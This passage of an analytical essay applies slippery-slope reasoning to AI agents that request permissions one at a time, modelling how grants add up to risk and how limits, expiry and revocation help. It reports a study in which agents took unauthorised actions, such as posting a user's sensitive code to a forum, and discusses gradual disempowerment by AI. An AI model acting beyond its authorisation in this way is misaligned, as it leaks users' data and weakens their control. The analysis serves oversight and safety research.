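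The standard objection to slippery-slope arguments is that they prove too much. Almost any decision could be the first step towards something bad, and a society that refused every first step could never allow a police search or punish a fraudulent advertisement. Refusing may also be a first step towards something bad. Critics add that if people can distinguish the first step from the bad outcome today, they can do so tomorrow. Volokh replies that the danger depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators are likely to draw that line, not on whether they could.

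The objection defeats an argument that rests only on A's resemblance to B, but it is weaker against one that names a mechanism and estimates its effect. If A is worth 1 unit and B would be a loss of 20, the risk of B justifies refusing A only if accepting A raises the probability of B by more than five percentage points. In the ten-demand model the mechanism is explicit, because each slice lowers the defender's chance of winning by a tenth. Few political cases allow such precise estimates, so the same argument may justify refusing one first step and accepting another that looks just like it.

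Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases where most people agree that A is a good idea, but A fails because some of them fear it will lead to B. A firm limit on later steps can help. If a constitutional right reliably prevents confiscation, gun owners can vote for registration on its merits, just as Eve can safely take a million pieces of apple if a contract rules out taking the rest.

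## Permissions granted one at a time to AI agents

The user of an AI agent can end up granting far more access than she would have agreed to at the start, even though she usually decides on every request herself. In Volokh's example, by contrast, gun owners fear a first step because other people will decide on the next one.

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for its user by operating other software. Its permissions are the things the user lets it do, such as reading her files, sending messages, spending her money or running code. Each request for a permission is an offer she may accept or reject.

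AI agents tend to ask for permissions one at a time because nobody knows in advance which ones a task will need. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, contrast agents with apps that can list the data they need at installation. An agent works out what to do as it goes along, so the need for a passport number may become clear only halfway through booking a flight.

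Instructions also leave a lot open. In Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website. This doesn't settle what the agent may buy or promise, so it has to use discretion, as a human representative would. Kolt expects the limits of its authority to emerge through repeated interpretation and interaction. The user could avoid requests for permission by granting everything at the start, but the agent would then have much more access than it needs.

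### Small risks that add up

Suppose each permission carries an independent 0.1% risk of serious harm, such as a leak of a firm's customer records. The chance that 500 permissions cause no such harm is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so together they carry a risk of about 39%.

Whether that is too much depends on what the leak would cost. Suppose each grant saves the user a dollar's worth of work, and the leak can happen only once. If the leak would cost $5,000, the first grant has an expected cost of $5 and isn't worth making. All 500 grants would save $500 at an expected cost of about $1,970. If the leak would cost only $500, the first grant has an expected cost of 50 cents, and all 500 save $500 at an expected cost of about $197, so she should make every grant despite the 39% risk.

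So deciding one at a time does no harm here if she weighs each risk correctly. She goes wrong if she treats a 0.1% risk as zero, because every grant then looks like a free dollar. The agent who ignored small risks and traded away her million made the same mistake.

The 39% figure also assumes that the risks of the grants are independent. Suppose the only danger is a hidden flaw that would cause a leak after any grant, and there is a 0.1% chance that the agent has it. Then 500 grants are no riskier than one. At the other extreme, if no two grants could both cause the leak, the total risk would be 500 × 0.1% = 50%. A user who knows only the risk of each grant can therefore conclude only that the risk of the series is between 0.1% and 50%.

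### Permissions that do harm together

An AI agent that can both read private files and send messages could leak those files. With only one of these permissions, it is unlikely to leak them, because it lacks either the files or a way to send them.

Suppose each permission is worth 1 to the user, and every pair of permissions that the agent holds together costs her 0.05 in expected harm. Since n permissions form n(n−1)/2 pairs, their net value is

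V(n) = n − 0.05 × n(n−1)/2.

| Permissions held | Pairs | Net value | Effect of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.95 |
| 10 | 45 | 7.75 | +0.50 |
| 20 | 190 | 10.50 | 0 |
| 21 | 210 | 10.50 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 435 | 8.25 | −0.50 |
| 41 | 820 | 0 | −1.05 |
| 50 | 1,225 | −11.25 | −1.50 |

Net value peaks at 20 or 21 permissions, falls to zero at 41 and is negative after that. Yet every permission is favourable on its own, because a single permission forms no pairs and is worth 1. A user who asks only whether each new permission is harmless by itself will therefore accept every one.

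Remembering only the most recent permissions doesn't help her much. If she checks each request against the last ten, she counts a loss of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and still sees a net gain of 0.5 every time. She has to remember at least 21 permissions before any request looks like a net loss.

### Why the user is better placed than Eve

Taking any single piece of apple isn't a mistake when Eve compares it with refusing that piece. In the example with pairs, however, the 22nd permission is a mistake, as the user can discover by checking it against the permissions the agent already has. The user's series is finite, so her total can't suddenly drop at a limit, and some set of permissions is best. She doesn't need to know how many requests are coming, because she can stop when one more permission would do more harm than good.

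She can also often undo a grant, whereas Eve can't return a piece she has eaten. Later requests depend on which ones she grants, so she isn't in the no-influence case. An agent that can read her email may find appointments there and ask for her calendar next. If she refuses access to her email, the agent may never ask for her calendar.

This influence can also work against her. Suppose she will receive 50 requests, and one of them is for permission to change the permission settings. It is worth 3 to her instead of 1, because it saves her from dealing with routine requests. If she grants it and remains in control, she can add 19 or 20 of the others and reach a total of 12.5. Without it, her best total is 10.5. But if granting it means she can no longer refuse or withdraw anything, and the agent ends up with all 50 permissions, her total is −9.25.

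Let p be her credence that she would lose control in this way. Granting the permission is worthwhile only if

12.5(1 − p) − 9.25p > 10.5,

which holds if p is below about 9%. When the agent holds few other permissions, this one is favourable given the past at any value of p, because that test supposes that she accepts nothing later. It is therefore the wrong test for a grant that takes later decisions out of her hands. Fearon's strategic territory posed a similar problem, since its effect on later bargaining mattered more than its size.

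A permission can be hard to reverse for more ordinary reasons. Withdrawing access to a file doesn't recall a copy the agent has already sent to a customer. A firm that dismisses its bookkeepers once an agent does the accounts can still withdraw the agent's access, but it then has nobody to do the accounts.

### What agents do with their permissions

A permission usually covers more than the user has in mind. For example, an agent needs access to her inbox to suggest which emails to delete, and that access may also let it delete them.

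Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents do things their users haven't authorised. They collected 44 documented cases and developed them into 286 tasks in a simulated computer environment. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would go beyond it. They left those actions technically possible but made sure the agent could finish without them. They ran every task with four language models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

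The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations of model, effort and program. In one task, the user asked for the cause of a programming error and allowed the agent to consult an online forum. The agent reported the right answer, but it had also posted sensitive code in a reply on the forum. This required access to both the code and the forum, as in the example with pairs.

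Users can't infer from a good result that the agent stayed within its instructions, because 19.1% of the runs that completed the task included an unauthorised action. Rates were almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%).

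The 19.2% figure comes from tasks based on known failures, so it isn't an estimate for everyday use. It may be too low even for these tasks, because Zhang and colleagues counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance. Many of those actions caused no direct harm, so the figure is weak evidence of how likely a serious leak is. Each task also had a five-minute limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents overstep more often as their permissions accumulate.

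Agents that consulted the user before finishing took unauthorised actions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, program, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may have prevented some of these actions, but agents may also have asked more often when the limits were easy to see. The simulated user was also an unusually good supervisor because it refused every unauthorised proposal the agents put to it.

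### How carefully people decide

Real users are less reliable. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, five of which included data that the task didn't need. For each item, they could choose to share it always, share it this once, refuse this once or refuse always.

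All but 3.0% of participants at some point shared more than the task required. When they wrongly believed that an item was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. When they correctly recognised that it was unnecessary, they still shared it more than a third of the time. People also made the opposite mistake, withholding social security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task required them.

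The choices were hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by sharing. But they had just answered questions about privacy and read a warning that the assistant might ask for too much, which probably made them more careful than usual.

Wu and colleagues propose software that would learn from a user's decisions and make later ones for her. It predicted participants' choices correctly 85.1% of the time. This could spare her many interruptions, but it wouldn't solve the problem of pairs, because if her decisions each look reasonable but add up to a bad set, accurate predictions of them will add up to the same set.

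*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates could mean only that nearly all the requests are harmless, so a better test is whether people notice a dangerous one. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time.

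They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition made them less careful, but they missed about five in six even near the start. They might have paid more attention if they had been working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support its decision to rely less on such prompts. Still, the results give little reason to think that people who approve requests one by one examine each of them.

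Many users also grant a single permission that replaces a large number of later decisions. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that in effect let it run any command without asking. They could delete the rule, but until they did, they received no requests that they could refuse.

### Whether one yes leads to another

Agreeing to a small request may itself make people more willing to agree to a larger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and the best-known evidence for it is a pair of experiments that Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. In one, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about household soap. A few days later, they asked whether five or six men could come into the house for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. About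 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the larger request.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked residents to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign with a similar message.

Later results are much weaker. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine. The technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland that year, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Meta-analyses tend to find small effects, and no later study has found one as large as in the original experiments. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, which concerns blood donation, discusses an opposite effect, in which people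 who have made a small gesture of support become less likely to do more.

Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, followed a small request with a larger one, either immediately or two days later, and from either the same person or a different one. When the same person asked again immediately, people agreed to the larger request less often than a control group that heard only that request. In the other three conditions, they agreed more often than the control group.

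An AI agent that asks for one permission after another resembles that last condition. But the effect is also thought to depend on people having no reason to agree except goodwill, and a user grants permissions to get her own work done. None of these experiments involved AI agents, and they give only weak grounds for expecting one grant to make the next more likely. The decline in attention over a session of prompts is better evidence that asking repeatedly is risky.

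### Handing over a whole society

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future through a long series of steps like these, without any sudden seizure of power by AI systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Governments need taxpayers and officials, for example, and companies need workers and customers.
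2. As AI systems become cheaper and better than people at more of this work, competition gives each organisation a reason to hand more of it over.
3. Each handover slightly reduces the need for people, and with it their ability to influence the institution through votes, purchases or the threat to stop working.
4. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. Those with economic power can shape politics and culture, for instance, and changes in culture affect what people vote for and buy.
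5. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may no longer have the means to do so.

Many people take these steps, which makes the problem harder than it is for a single user. Suppose 100 people each own a firm. An owner who replaces her staff with AI gains 1, but each of the 100 owners, including her, loses 0.02 because they have slightly less influence over their society. She gains 0.98 whatever the others do, so replacing her staff is dominant. If they all do it, each gains 1 and loses 2, for a net loss of 1. The proof that finitely many dominant offers are safe to accept doesn't apply, because it concerned a single agent and these owners have conflicting interests.

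In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements, conflict, and changes in how people understand AI. Expectations can also change events. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause its failure, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take control could provoke a reaction long before it does.

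Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end. But opponents need influence, and according to the argument for gradual disempowerment, each step reduces the influence they have. Opposition is therefore much more likely to succeed early than late. Jedlička also lists lock-in as a mechanism that could shape the outcome, so this criticism doesn't imply that people could always reverse the process.

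Another objection is that AI systems might faithfully carry out their owners' wishes. The owners of AI-run companies would then keep their power, and the danger would be that power becomes concentrated in a few hands rather than that humanity as a whole loses it. That would still be a disaster for most people, but it would call for different remedies.

### Limits, expiry dates and revocation

For a single user's agent, the remedies depend on why the series goes wrong. The user can fix a limit in advance, as Eve would with a binding contract. In the example with pairs, a limit of 20 permissions gives her the full 10.5, even if she never notices the loss from each pair. But she may not know the right limit. If each pair lowers her total by 0.1, a limit of 20 leaves her with 1, while a limit of 10 gives her 5.5. If each pair lowers it by 0.05, a limit of 10 gives her 7.75. A user who is unsure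 which of these two figures is right risks losing less by choosing the lower limit.

A limit on the number of grants can also cap the total risk when the risks are independent. If each grant carries a 0.1% risk, she can make 51 grants before the total reaches 5%. But a limit that she can raise with one click does not bind her, and she may raise it whenever the next permission looks harmless. In a firm, someone other than the person waiting for the task to finish could control the limit.

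Grants that expire keep permissions from accumulating. If the agent asks for one new permission a day and each lapses after 20 days, it never holds more than 20. Expiry therefore limits the number of dangerous pairs. It also reduces risks that depend on how long the agent has a permission, such as the theft of a stored password. It doesn't prevent harm that occurs as soon as the user grants a permission, so 500 such grants still carry a 39% risk even if each expires before the next.

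Expiry also means more prompts. If she still needs all 20 permissions, she has to renew an average of one a day. People who approve new requests without reading them will probably approve renewals the same way. But a permission she has forgotten about ends automatically.

Reviewing the whole set of permissions is closest to the version of the puzzles in which all the offers are made at once. Suppose 20 requests worth 1 each come first, followed by 20 worth 1.5 each, and each pair of granted permissions reduces the total value by 0.05. A user who decides on each request as it arrives, taking full account of what the agent already holds, grants the first 20 and then ten of the better ones, after which another would add nothing. Her 30 permissions are worth 20 + 15 − 21.75 = 13.25. If she considered all 40 requests together, she would grant only the 20 better ones, worth 30 − 9.5 = 20.5. Deciding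 on requests as they arrive can therefore leave her worse off even if she accounts for every earlier grant.

People seem more willing to object when they see several steps together. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for single permissions. Caution doesn't explain all of these rejections, since people may also reject a plan because they would prefer another way of doing the task. But seeing the whole plan at least gives them a chance to notice if it combines private files with a public forum.

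If the user can revoke permissions, she doesn't have to see all the requests in advance. With 30 permissions in place, withdrawing one loses her the 1 it is worth but saves her 29 × 0.05 = 1.45. By withdrawing the less useful permissions and reconsidering the requests she refused, she can reach the same total of 20.5 one step at a time. She has to compare each permission with the rest of the set, though, because each withdrawal considered on its own looks like a loss of 1, just as granting each permission looked like a gain.

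Revocation is only useful while it remains possible and affordable. Requests that would make later revocation harder therefore deserve the closest individual scrutiny, even if they look no more dangerous than the others. A firm may also have to pay to keep revocation possible, for example by employing a bookkeeper who can still do the accounts without the agent.
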